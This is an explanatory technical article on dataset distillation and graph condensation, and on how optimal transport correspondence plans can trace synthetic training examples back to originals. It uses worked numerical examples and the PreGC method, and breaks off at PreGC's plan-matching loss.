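# Tracing Compressed Synthetic Training Data Back to the Original Examples

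## Compressed training sets and the record they lack

Dataset distillation is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set (the original set) with a much smaller artificial one (the synthetic set). The aim is for a model trained on the synthetic set to perform about as well as one trained on the original set. An optimisation procedure builds each synthetic example number by number, and the result is usually not a copy of any original example. The procedure normally keeps no record of which original examples went into each synthetic one. Some methods do supply such a record, called a correspondence plan, which is a table of how much of each original example goes to each synthetic one.

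Chen and Selvan (2025), in *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation*, define the task for N original examples and M synthetic ones, with M far smaller than N. A model trained from scratch on the M examples should do comparably well on new data to a model trained on all N, or even better. ("Dataset condensation" is another name for the same thing.)

### From 50,000 images to 100

CIFAR-10, a common test case, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang et al., 2022) reduced this training set to ten synthetic images per class, or 100 in all. A classifier trained on those 100 images labelled 65.3% of unseen photographs correctly. The same kind of classifier reached 84.8% when trained on all 50,000 originals and 26.0% when trained on 100 originals picked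 at random.

So "about as well" overstates the result at this size, though the synthetic images are far more useful than the same number of real ones. The gap narrows as the synthetic set grows. *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021) reports 80.8% with 1,250 synthetic images per class, but that set is a quarter of the size of the original.

The older way to shrink a training set, called coreset selection, is to keep a few good originals and discard the rest. Lei and Tao (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation*, point out that the selected examples stay unmodified, which limits how much information a small selection can hold. Distillation removes that limit by editing the examples freely, but an edited example, unlike a selected one, is not a record of where it came from.

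People compress training sets mostly to save time and storage when they have to train many models on the same data. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) looked for the best of 720 network designs for CIFAR-10. Training all of them on the full set took 8,604 minutes, or about six days. Training them on 100 synthetic images took 19 minutes, plus around 50 minutes to make the images. The design they picked this way scored 84.5% after full training, compared with 85.9% for the one picked by the six-day search.

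Another use is continual learning, where a model has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones and can keep only a small memory of past data. On a 100-class dataset, with room for 20 images per class, Zhao and Bilen got a final accuracy of 34.4% by storing synthetic images and 24.8% by storing randomly chosen originals. Some researchers also hope that synthetic sets will protect the privacy of the people in the original data, but tracing the synthetic examples back could weaken that protection.

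### How an optimiser makes synthetic examples

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the algorithm runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Distillation uses the same method to adjust the pixels of the synthetic images.

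The most direct version, which Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network on the synthetic images. The outer loop measures that network's loss on the original images, then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how each synthetic pixel should change. Lei and Tao explain that working back through a long training run takes a lot of computation and memory. Three families of methods instead optimize something easier to compute.

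Gradient matching is based on the idea that two training sets should produce similar networks if they push a network's parameters in the same direction at every step. Zhao and colleagues begin with synthetic images of pure noise and a network with random parameters. They compute the average gradient for 256 original images of one class, then do the same for the synthetic images of that class. They adjust the synthetic pixels to bring the directions of the two gradients closer together. After doing this for every class, they train the network a little on the synthetic images and repeat. They also restart with new random networks, up to 1,000 times, so that the images don't suit only one network. Training on ten synthetic images per class gave 44.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

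Trajectory matching compares long stretches of training because, as Cazenavette and colleagues argued, small errors in single steps add up over a whole run. They first trained 200 networks on the original set and saved the parameters after each pass through the data. To improve the synthetic images, they started a new network from one of these saved points, trained it for a few steps on synthetic images, and compared its parameters with those the saved network had reached after many more steps on real data. The loss is the squared distance between these two end points, divided by the squared distance between the starting point and the saved network's end point. This method produced the 65.3% figure. Its drawback, which *TGDD* (2025) also raises, is that the saved runs take up a lot of storage. The 200 CIFAR runs, at about 60 megabytes each, need roughly 12 gigabytes.

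Distribution matching drops the training steps altogether. Zhao and Bilen pass original and synthetic images of the same class through a network with random parameters, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. They then adjust the synthetic images until the average features of the two groups agree, using a fresh random network at each step. For one class with N original images $x_i$ and M synthetic images $s_k$, and with $\psi$ standing for the network, the loss is

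$$L=\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(x_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\psi(s_k)\Big\rVert^2$$

In practice, the method uses a random batch of 256 originals instead of all N. With 50 images per class, it took under 20 minutes to match the accuracy that an improved form of gradient matching reached in 15 hours. With ten images per class, it reached 48.9% accuracy.

Researchers have since added other families. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) lists these three alongside generative distillation and decoupled distillation, which trains a teacher network first and distils afterwards.

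### Graphs and their condensed versions

Much of the work on tracing synthetic examples concerns graphs. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined in pairs by edges. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. Every node has features, such as a list of the words in the paper, and may have a label, such as the paper's subject area.

A graph neural network predicts labels from features and edges. In a typical design, each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, then applies a learned transformation. In a citation graph, after two layers, a paper's features include information from the papers it cites and the papers those cite. This matters for tracing because an original node affects training through its neighbours as well as through its own features and label.

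Graph condensation is dataset distillation for graphs. It turns one large graph into a small synthetic graph with its own nodes, edges, features and labels. Hashemi, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Reduction*, identify GCond as the first method of this kind. GCond uses gradient matching, much as image distillation does. A small network takes the features of two synthetic nodes and outputs the strength of the edge between them, so no edge in the condensed graph is copied from the original. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025) criticizes GCond for ignoring the structural information that links the two graphs, and reports that a later method, SGDD, uses optimal transport to transfer some of that information to the condensed graph.

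### Where the link gets lost

A synthetic CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 adjustable numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a set of 100 images has 307,200. The optimiser can set these numbers to anything that lowers the loss, and the resulting images need not resemble any particular photograph.

The loss doesn't pair originals with synthetic images either. In distribution matching, the gradient for one synthetic image $s_j$ is

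$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{2}{M}\,J(s_j)^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(x_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\psi(s_k)\Big)$$

where $J(s_j)$ describes how the features of $s_j$ respond to changes in its pixels. The original images appear only inside an average, and it is the same average for every synthetic image of the class. Two very different batches of photographs with the same average features would change the synthetic images in exactly the same way. This isn't a quirk of one method, since *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) finds that most distribution-matching methods compare only averages.

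Gradient matching has the same problem, with an added complication. Zhao and Bilen show that, in the network's last layer, the average gradient for a class amounts to a weighted average of features, with more weight on images the network classifies badly. These weights change with every network and every step, so there is no single set of weights to record at the end.

A log of which originals were in each batch would be close to useless for tracing. Distribution matching runs for 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and each step draws 256 of the 5,000 originals in a class. Each original is therefore drawn about 1,000 times on average, and each time it helps to change every synthetic image of its class, so the log would list every ship photograph as a source of every synthetic ship.

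With trajectory matching there isn't even a batch to log, because once the 200 networks are trained, the method uses the original photographs only as starting points for the synthetic images. All other information about the photographs comes from the saved parameters, which already combine the influence of all 50,000.

Cazenavette and colleagues start from real photographs, as do Zhao and Bilen, so they could easily record which photograph each synthetic image began as, but that record would omit everything the optimiser added afterwards. Zhao and colleagues tried both noise and real photographs as starting points and got comparable accuracy, which suggests that most of what makes the images useful comes from the optimisation.

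Looking at the compressed images does little to trace them back to the original examples. Zhao and colleagues found no clear class structure in the CIFAR-10 images from the 2018 method. The images from their own method look like prototypes of each class, and later methods also produce recognisable objects. But recognising a horse doesn't narrow down which of the 5,000 horse photographs mattered, because it only identifies the class, which the label already gives.

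A synthetic image's appearance can also mislead about where its information came from. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled a "banana" image twice from the same banana photographs, once in a set of fruits and once in a set of yellow things. The banana from the yellow set came out much greener. They attribute this to the networks picking out different features of a class depending on which other classes are in the task. If so, photographs of other yellow objects helped shape the synthetic banana, and a search through the banana photographs alone would miss them.

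### The missing correspondence, and two questions about it

Hashemi and colleagues stated the problem for graphs in 2024. Their survey compares three ways of making a graph smaller. Sparsification keeps only some of the original nodes and edges. Coarsening merges groups of nodes into "super-nodes" and produces a table with a row for each original node, a column for each super-node, and a 1 wherever the node belongs to that super-node. Condensation creates a new graph from scratch. The survey calls a method interpretable if the nodes of the original graph can be matched to those of the reduced one. By that definition, sparsification and coarsening are interpretable, and condensation is not.

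The survey returns to this among its open problems. It's unclear how to interpret the synthetic features, because compression turns a list of which words occur in a paper into a list of arbitrary decimal numbers. In the graph's structure, "a clear correspondence between synthetic and real nodes is often lacking", so it's uncertain how well the synthetic nodes capture information from the real ones. Hashemi and colleagues knew of an exception, MCond, which learns an explicit mapping between the two sets of nodes. However, MCond uses the mapping to connect new nodes to the synthetic graph rather than to explain the graph.

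Defining interpretability this way assumes that knowing which nodes go together would explain what the condensed graph does. It conflates two questions that can have different answers. Suppose a classifier trained on 100 synthetic images labels a photograph of a frog as a cat. One question is what the ten synthetic cats were made from. This is their provenance, which a correspondence plan is an attempt to identify. The other question is which of the 50,000 originals are responsible for the mistake, meaning the classifier would have labelled the frog correctly if they had been missing when the synthetic set was made. That is a question about influence, or how much a model's behaviour would change if a training example had more or less weight.

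Provenance and influence can differ. If the original set contains 300 nearly identical photographs of one cat, together they might account for most of a synthetic cat, and a correspondence plan could correctly give each of them a large share. But removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because the other 299 are nearly the same. A few odd frog photographs, with no share in any synthetic cat, might cause the classifier's mistake. Provenance is also defined before anyone trains a model on the synthetic set, whereas influence depends on which behaviour one asks about and how the model was trained.

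## What a correspondence plan states

A correspondence plan for N original examples and M synthetic ones is a table P with N rows and M columns. The entry $P_{ij}$ is zero or positive and gives the amount, called mass, of original example i that goes to synthetic example j. Usually the original set has a total mass of 1, and each original example has an equal mass of 1/N.

A small example with numbers instead of images shows how such a table works. The original examples are 0, 1, 2, 3, 12 and 13, each with a mass of 1/6. The synthetic examples are 1.5 and 12.5. The simplest plan sends each original to the nearest synthetic example:

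| Original | To 1.5 | To 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 13 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Column total | 4/6 | 2/6 |

Each row shows how an original example is distributed among the synthetic ones. Dividing the row's entries by their total gives the fraction of the original that goes to each synthetic example. All of original 3, for instance, goes to synthetic example 1.5. Each column shows what a synthetic example receives from the originals, and dividing by the column total gives its composition. Synthetic example 1.5 is a quarter each of originals 0, 1, 2 and 3, while 12.5 is half 12 and half 13.

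The same entry can look very different when read by row or by column. Suppose a plan divides 5,000 horse photographs evenly among ten synthetic horses, with each photograph going to just one of them. A photograph's row shows that it belongs entirely to one synthetic horse. In that horse's column, the photograph is one of 500 with a share of 0.2% each, so the column gives no basis for ranking them.

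### Optimal transport and its fixed totals

Unlike nearest-point assignment, which fills in each row separately, optimal transport fills in the whole table at once to minimize the total cost of moving the mass of one set onto the other. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) illustrates the problem with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds a known amount of raw material, each factory needs a known amount, and each route has a set price per unit. The problem is to find the cheapest set of deliveries that empties every warehouse and supplies every factory. In tracing synthetic data, the original examples are the warehouses and the synthetic examples are the factories.

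In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j}P_{ij}=a_i,\qquad \sum_{i}P_{ij}=b_j .$$

The cost matrix C gives the penalty for moving one unit of mass from original i to synthetic example j, commonly the squared distance between them. The required row totals $a_i$ and column totals $b_j$ are the marginals. A table that solves the problem is a transport plan.

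The marginals can determine which synthetic example an original is matched to. People often give every synthetic example the same mass, 1/M, without knowing whether the originals divide into equal groups. In the six-number example, 1.5 and 12.5 must then each receive a mass of 1/2, or three originals' worth. Four originals lie near 1.5, so one original's worth of mass from that group has to go to 12.5.

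Sending an original x to 12.5 instead of 1.5 raises the cost per unit of mass by

$$(x-12.5)^2-(x-1.5)^2=154-22x,$$

which is 154 for original 0, 132 for 1, 110 for 2 and 88 for 3. Original 3 is the cheapest to send away, so the transport plan sends 0, 1 and 2 to 1.5, and 3, 12 and 13 to 12.5. There's a shortcut for points on a line, which Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves correct for squared distance: sort both sets and fill the synthetic examples from left to right. It gives the same plan.

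The plan now traces a third of synthetic example 12.5 to original 3, even though 3 is 9.5 away from 12.5 and only 1.5 away from the other synthetic example. If the originals were photographs of four sitting cats and two running ones, a third of the synthetic running cat would trace back to a sitting cat. The error comes from requiring equal totals, not from the solver, since no plan with these totals has a smaller total distance.

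The costs do indicate a problem. The total is 15.6, compared with 0.9 for nearest-point assignment, and original 3 accounts for 15.0 of the 15.6. Anyone using a transport plan as a trace should therefore check the cost of each match as well as its mass.

Exact transport plans are convenient for tracing because they can be mostly zeros. Peyré shows that there is always an optimal plan with at most N + M − 1 positive entries. For 5,000 photographs and ten synthetic images, that is at most 5,009 entries out of 50,000. Every photograph needs at least one positive entry, so at most nine photographs are split between synthetic images. Each of the others is assigned to a single synthetic image, although the example above shows that this assignment can be wrong.

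### Sinkhorn iterations and the blurred trace

Exact transport gets slow on large problems. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, described the computation as prohibitive once each side has more than a few hundred entries, and proposed a smoother problem that a much faster algorithm can solve. It subtracts a reward for spreading mass out:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

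with the same marginals as before. H is the entropy of the table, which is low when a few entries hold all the mass and high when many entries share it. The number ε sets how much the spreading counts against the transport cost. This change is called entropic regularisation.

The solution always has the form $P_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ is large for cheap matches and close to zero for expensive ones. Only the row factors $u_i$ and column factors $v_j$ are unknown. The Sinkhorn iterations find them by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

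1. Compute K from the costs and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Correct the rows by setting $u_i=a_i/\sum_jK_{ij}v_j$. Every row total is now right, but the column totals usually aren't.
3. Correct the columns by setting $v_j=b_j/\sum_iK_{ij}u_i$. Every column total is now right, but this usually upsets the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are close enough, then compute the table from u, K and v.

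On the six numbers with ε = 10, the first row correction gives almost exactly the nearest-point plan. More than 99.9% of original 3 goes to 1.5, because no step has enforced the column totals yet. Those totals are about 2/3 and 1/3 when they should be equal, so the column correction multiplies the first column by about 3/4 and the second by about 3/2. The next row correction restores the row totals. Repeating these corrections to satisfy the marginals gradually undoes the sensible initial match. The share of original 3 that goes to 1.5 drops to 88% after ten more rounds and 45% after fifteen, and eventually settles at 27%.

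The regularisation also changes the other rows. This table gives the percentage of each original that goes to 1.5, with the rest going to 12.5:

| Original | Exact transport | ε = 10 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.6 | 74 |
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 65 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 | 60 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0 | 17 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.0 | 14 |

At ε = 10, original 2 sends almost a quarter of its mass to 12.5, which it doesn't resemble. At ε = 100, even original 13 sends 14% of its mass to 1.5. The figure for original 3 appears to improve between ε = 10 and ε = 100 only because every row is moving towards an even split. As ε grows without limit, $P_{ij}$ approaches $a_ib_j$, so every row has the same proportions and the plan no longer distinguishes one original from another.

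This blurring is a defect only for some purposes. *Computational Optimal Transport* traces the idea to transport planners, who found that real traffic spreads over more routes than the optimal solution uses, so a diffuse plan predicted it better. For tracing examples, the spread is mostly an effect of ε and gives little information about the examples themselves.

Peyré proves that every entry of a regularised plan is positive when the costs are finite and the marginals are positive. With 5,000 photographs and ten synthetic images, all 50,000 entries are above zero, so strictly speaking every photograph contributes to every synthetic image. Anyone who wants a shorter list has to choose a cut-off. The value of ε has to be judged against the costs, because it's in the same units. An ε of 10 is small next to squared distances above 100, but it would blur the whole plan if the largest squared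 distance were 1.

### Relaxing the totals

Original 3 is no longer misplaced if the synthetic examples can have unequal masses. Peyré shows that when the column totals are completely free, the optimal plan sends each original to its nearest synthetic example. In the six-number example, this gives 1.5 a mass of 2/3 and 12.5 a mass of 1/3, as in the first table. The unequal masses are useful because they show what share of the originals each synthetic example stands for.

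Unbalanced transport is a compromise between free and fixed totals. It replaces the exact requirement with a penalty for missing it. Keeping the row totals exact and relaxing only the columns gives

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}+\tau\sum_j\Big(c_j\log\frac{c_j}{b_j}-c_j+b_j\Big),\qquad c_j=\sum_iP_{ij}.$$

Here $c_j$ is the mass that synthetic example j receives, $b_j$ is the mass it was meant to receive, and τ scales the penalty for a mismatch. The penalty is zero when the two masses are equal.

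For the six numbers, the result depends on how τ log 2 compares with 88, the extra transport cost of sending original 3 to the wrong place. As long as τ is below about 127, the best plan sends all of original 3 to 1.5. At τ = 1,000, the penalty is so strong that only 13% of original 3 goes to 1.5, and as τ increases further, the plan approaches the earlier plan with equal totals. Relaxing the marginals therefore fixes the error only if τ is small enough, and in a real dataset nobody knows in advance which matches are errors.

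The row totals can be relaxed too, which lets the plan leave part of an original unassigned. Peyré gives an example from biology, where researchers match cells measured at one time to cells measured later. Some cells die in between and others divide, so forcing every unit of mass to reappear would produce false matches. In a compressed training set, an original with a low row total might be one that has no good counterpart among the synthetic examples, which a plan with fixed row totals would not show. But if τ is very small and both sets of totals are relaxed, leaving mass unassigned adds less to the objective being minimized than moving it does. In the six-number example almost nothing would move, because no original coincides with a synthetic example.

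*Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems* (Chizat, Peyré and colleagues, 2016) extends the Sinkhorn approach to problems like these. The algorithm still only rescales rows and columns. In Peyré's version for this type of penalty on both sides, each correction is raised to the power τ/(τ + ε). Because this power is less than 1, the algorithm moves the totals towards their targets without forcing them to match.

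Another option, partial transport, fixes how much mass to move and treats the marginals as upper limits. *Supervised Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (Cang, Wu and Zhao, 2024) defines both partial and unbalanced transport. If the plan for the six numbers has to move only 5/6 of the mass, originals 12 and 13 go to 12.5, and originals 1 and 2 go to 1.5. This removes the bad match, but the plan is no longer unique. The last sixth to be moved also goes to 1.5, and it can come from original 0, original 3 or any mixture of the two, because both are 1.5 away.

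Exact marginals cause the same trouble outside distillation. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes transport's sensitivity to outliers to the exact marginals, which give every sample equal weight, so it relaxes them. *Optimal Transport for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) also replaces the hard constraint with a soft penalty, to address a related problem in which a plan computed on a small random batch goes wrong because the batch isn't representative. Many distillation methods also work with random batches of originals. A batch with too many sitting cats can produce the same kind of false match as the six numbers, even if the column totals would suit the full dataset.

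### Generating, steering and retrospective plans

A correspondence plan may be used to generate the synthetic examples, used to guide an optimiser that makes them, or calculated after the original and synthetic sets are finished. The table of shares doesn't show which of these happened. The numbers could be the same in all three cases, but they would mean different things.

In a generating plan, each synthetic example is the weighted mean of its column:

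$$s_j=\frac{\sum_iP_{ij}x_i}{\sum_iP_{ij}}.$$

The k-means clustering algorithm assigns each original to the nearest synthetic point, replaces each synthetic point with the mean of its originals, and repeats until nothing changes. In the nearest-point plan for the six numbers, each synthetic point is already the mean of its originals, since the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 1.5 and the mean of 12 and 13 is 12.5. If k-means made those two synthetic examples, anyone could rebuild them from the first table and the originals. The shares would also be exact weights. Original 3 has a weight of one quarter in 1.5, so raising it by 0.4 with the plan unchanged would raise the synthetic example by 0.1. GECC, a clustering method for graphs, builds its synthetic nodes in a similar way.

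Transport with fixed totals can also generate synthetic examples. With equal masses of 1/2, one column contains 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 1, and the other contains 3, 12 and 13, with a mean of 9.33. If a method used this plan to produce a synthetic example at 9.33, original 3 would make up a third of it. The synthetic example might be poor, but the record would be accurate. The same column is misleading for a synthetic example at 12.5 only because 12.5 isn't the column's mean.

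*Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters (2013)* points out that finding the M weighted points closest to a dataset is equivalent to k-means when closeness is measured by squared-distance transport and the weights are unrestricted.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Distillation via the Wasserstein Metric*, use this problem to distil images, and their method shows how a generating plan can turn into a steering one. They first pass all the images of a class through a trained classifier and keep the features from just before its final layer. They then look for a small number of weighted points that summarise those features, alternating between adjusting the weights and moving the points. With $t_{ij}$ for the plan's entries, $w_j$ for a point's weight and x for feature vectors, each move is

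$$\tilde{x}_j\leftarrow\tilde{x}_j-\frac{1}{w_j}\sum_it_{ij}(\tilde{x}_j-x_i)=\frac{1}{w_j}\sum_it_{ij}x_i .$$

The two sides are equal because column j of the plan sums to $w_j$. Each point therefore moves exactly to the weighted mean given by its column, and the plan used in the last move fully records where the points came from.

Those points are lists of features, but a classifier needs images to train on, so Liu and colleagues adjust the pixels of each synthetic image until its features are close to its assigned point. At the same time, they match statistics from inside the network, calculated over all the originals in the class. These statistics bring in information from every photograph in the class, including those with no share in the image's column, so the plan explains the image's target features but doesn't determine its pixels.

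A steering plan of a more direct kind appears inside the loss. Suppose the optimiser lowers $\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert\psi(x_i)-\psi(s_j)\rVert^2$, where ψ is again the network that computes features. With the plan held fixed, the gradient for one synthetic image is

$$2\,b_j\,J(s_j)^{\top}\big(\psi(s_j)-m_j\big),$$

where $m_j$ is the weighted mean of the features in its column. Unlike in ordinary distribution matching, each synthetic image has its own average here, so the plan really does influence which originals pull on which synthetic image. PreGC, which condenses graphs, and OPTICAL, which distils images, both use transport plans during optimisation.

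The final plan still doesn't record the whole process, because the distances and usually the plan change as the synthetic images change. A photograph could pull on an image for the first 10,000 steps and have an entry of zero in the final plan. Adding up the plans from every step wouldn't solve this, because later steps can undo earlier ones and $J(s_j)$ changes the strength and direction of every pull. Most losses also include terms that don't involve the plan.

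A retrospective plan matches two finished sets by minimizing a chosen cost function, and needs no information about how the synthetic set was made. Researchers studying cell populations compute such a plan when they have measurements from two times but didn't follow individual cells. Their plan is a hypothesis about which earlier cells became which later ones. In distillation, exact transport would return a complete table even if the synthetic images came from a different dataset, because the marginals require every original to be matched. The table therefore shows which examples are similar under the chosen cost function, and examples can be similar even if one wasn't derived from the other.

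Some retrospective plans could not have produced the synthetic examples by averaging. In the equal-totals plan, for example, the column for 12.5 has a mean of 9.33. A matching mean would be weaker evidence that a plan was used, because someone could have picked 1.5 and 12.5 without looking at the originals, and the nearest-point plan would still fit them perfectly. Only a generating plan records how the synthetic examples were made, because the method used it to calculate them.

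### Features, costs and ties

Every cost depends on how the examples are described. Suppose an original has two features, both 0, and the synthetic examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first is nearer. Dividing the second feature by four moves the other synthetic example to (0, 0.5), which makes it the nearer one and changes the trace, even though the underlying examples are the same. Images can be described in many more ways. A plan based on raw pixels might match photographs with similar backgrounds, while one based on a classifier's features would favour matches between images that are similar in whatever the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

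Even with fixed features and costs, there can be several optimal plans. Suppose two originals are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), two synthetic examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each point has a mass of 1/2. The squared distance from each original to each synthetic example is 1, so every plan that matches these masses is optimal. One such plan sends all of the first original's mass to (1, 0), and another sends it all to (0, 1).

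Small changes can then reverse the result. If the synthetic example at (1, 0) moves to (1.01, 0), the only optimal plan matches it with the original at (1, 1). If it moves to (0.99, 0), the plan matches it with the original at (0, 0) instead. Cang and colleagues warn that a similar sensitivity can make matches hard to interpret in Gromov–Wasserstein transport, a variant that compares the distances within each set and so can match sets with different kinds of features.

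Entropic regularisation always returns a single plan, but that doesn't settle which original belongs with which synthetic example. For the exact square, it puts 1/4 in every entry, whatever ε is. As ε shrinks towards zero, the regularised plan approaches the most spread-out of the optimal plans. This breaks ties without adding evidence about where any synthetic example came from.

These choices matter less for a generating plan. Different features or tie-breaking rules could have led to different synthetic examples, but the plan the method used is still the correct record of the ones it made. With a retrospective plan, two people who choose different features can get different traces from the same pair of datasets, and they cannot tell from the plans alone which trace is right.

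## Optimal transport between a graph and its condensed version

A graph condensed for one prediction task often works poorly for another. Methods such as GCond use the labels of one task to build the synthetic nodes, so a condensed citation network that works well for predicting a paper's topic may do badly at predicting its publication year. *Towards Pre-Trained Graph Condensation via Optimal Transport* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PreGC, which condenses the graph without labels and attaches them afterwards. To attach them, PreGC keeps a transport plan that records which original nodes each synthetic node stands for. The plan also guides the optimiser as it adjusts the synthetic graph, but the synthetic nodes are not weighted averages of the plan's columns.

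### Reconstruction error and fitting error

Yan and colleagues start by asking what would make a graph neural network learn the same thing from both graphs. They derive a general objective that includes earlier condensation methods as special cases. It has a reconstruction term, which concerns how well the synthetic nodes reproduce the originals' representations, and a fitting term, which concerns the labels. (A node's representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from its features and its neighbours' features.)

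A linear model shows why the error splits this way. Let Z hold the representations of the original nodes, one per row, and let $\tilde Z$ hold those of the synthetic nodes. Y holds the original labels, and W holds the weights that a model learned from the condensed graph. Let $\bar P$ be a correspondence plan with each row scaled to add up to 1, so that $\bar P\tilde Z$ rebuilds each original as a mixture of synthetic nodes. Then

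$$\lVert ZW-Y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert Z-\bar P\tilde Z\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert\ +\ \lVert \bar P\tilde ZW-Y\rVert .$$

The left side is the model's error on the original graph. On the right, the reconstruction error is large if the mixtures are far from the real representations. The fitting error is large if the predictions for the synthetic nodes, carried back through the plan, don't match the original labels.

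Only the fitting error involves labels, so PreGC can work on reconstruction before anyone has chosen a task. But good reconstruction isn't enough. If a biology paper and a computer science paper have nearly the same representation, one synthetic node can reconstruct both, and no model that relies on those representations will tell them apart.

### Diffusion with random step sizes

PreGC computes representations by diffusion, which spreads features along the edges of the graph. In a simple version, a step of size τ moves each node part of the way towards the average of its neighbours:

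$$z_i\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,z_i+\tau\,\bar z_i ,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is that average. Graph neural networks differ in how strongly they mix a node with its neighbours, so a synthetic graph fitted to one rate of mixing may suit only one type of network. PreGC varies the step sizes at random so that the synthetic graph has to match the original at many rates.

The step size can also change the correspondence. Take three papers in a row, a–b–c, where b is linked to both of the others and each paper has a single number as its feature. The condensed graph would normally be smaller, but three synthetic nodes, p–q–r, keep the arithmetic short. This table shows their values after one step:

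| Node | Original feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b (middle) | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| c | 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| p | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| q (middle) | 0 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| r | 10 | 9 | 5 |

PreGC matches the representations with ordinary optimal transport, using the distance between two representations as the cost. Yan and colleagues call the result the representation transport plan. At τ = 0.1, the plan sends a to q and b to p, as it would using the features alone. At τ = 0.5, it sends a to p and b to q, because diffusion has made the middle nodes resemble each other.

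An original node can therefore have a large entry in this plan because of its neighbours' features, even if its own features don't resemble the synthetic node's. In a citation network, tracing a synthetic node to paper b may mean tracing it to b together with the papers around it.

### Comparing edges as well as features

PreGC also computes a transport plan directly from the two graphs, before diffusion. Node features are easy to compare because every node has a feature list of the same length. Edges are harder because an edge between original nodes a and b has to be compared with an edge between two synthetic nodes, and that pair depends on which synthetic nodes the plan matches to a and b.

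*Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs* (Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, 2018) developed the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance for this kind of problem. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is based on the lowest cost of transporting one set of features onto another and ignores how the items are connected, while the Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares only the connections. The fused version uses both features and connections (*Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects*, Vayer, Chapel and Flamary, 2018).

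PreGC's graph transport plan minimizes

$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}\lVert X_i-\tilde X_j\rVert\,P_{ij}\;+\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{i,j,k,l}\lvert A_{ik}-\tilde A_{jl}\rvert\,P_{ij}P_{kl}$$

with fixed marginals. X and $\tilde X$ hold the features of the original and synthetic nodes. $A_{ik}$ is the strength of the edge between originals i and k, and $\tilde A_{jl}$ is the strength of the edge between synthetic nodes j and l. The second sum is large if the plan sends two linked originals to two synthetic nodes that have no link, or the other way round. Setting γ to 1 leaves only the features, and setting it to 0 leaves only the edges. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) gives the same two limits, with the weights labelled the other way round.

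In the three-paper example, each node has a mass of 1/3. Matching by features sends a to q, b to p and c to r. The feature cost is zero, but the links no longer line up: b is linked to c although p has no link to r, and a has no link to c although q is linked to r. Each mismatch appears twice in the sum with a weight of 1/9, so the structural cost is 4/9. Matching by position sends a to p, b to q and c to r. That has no structural cost, but its feature cost is 2/3. Position wins when

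$$\tfrac{2}{3}\gamma<\tfrac{4}{9}(1-\gamma),$$

which means γ below 0.4. Above 0.4, b traces to p instead. Neither answer is the true one, since γ only sets how much a difference in features should count against a difference in links.

The structural cost in fused Gromov–Wasserstein multiplies pairs of plan entries, so the problem can have several local solutions, and the plan an algorithm finds may depend on where it starts. The standard version also requires the two graphs to have equal total mass. *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (2025) removes that requirement and reports more robust classification and clustering when outliers corrupt the graphs. PreGC keeps the marginals fixed in both of its plans, so every original node must be matched to some synthetic node, even if none resembles it.

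### Making the two plans agree

PreGC now has two tables of the same size. The graph plan, $P^G$, compares the raw features and edges, while the representation plan, $P^Z$, compares nodes after diffusion. The plan-matching loss is the size of the difference between them:

$$L_{\text{plan}}=\lVert P^G-P^Z\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(P^G_{ij}-P^Z_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

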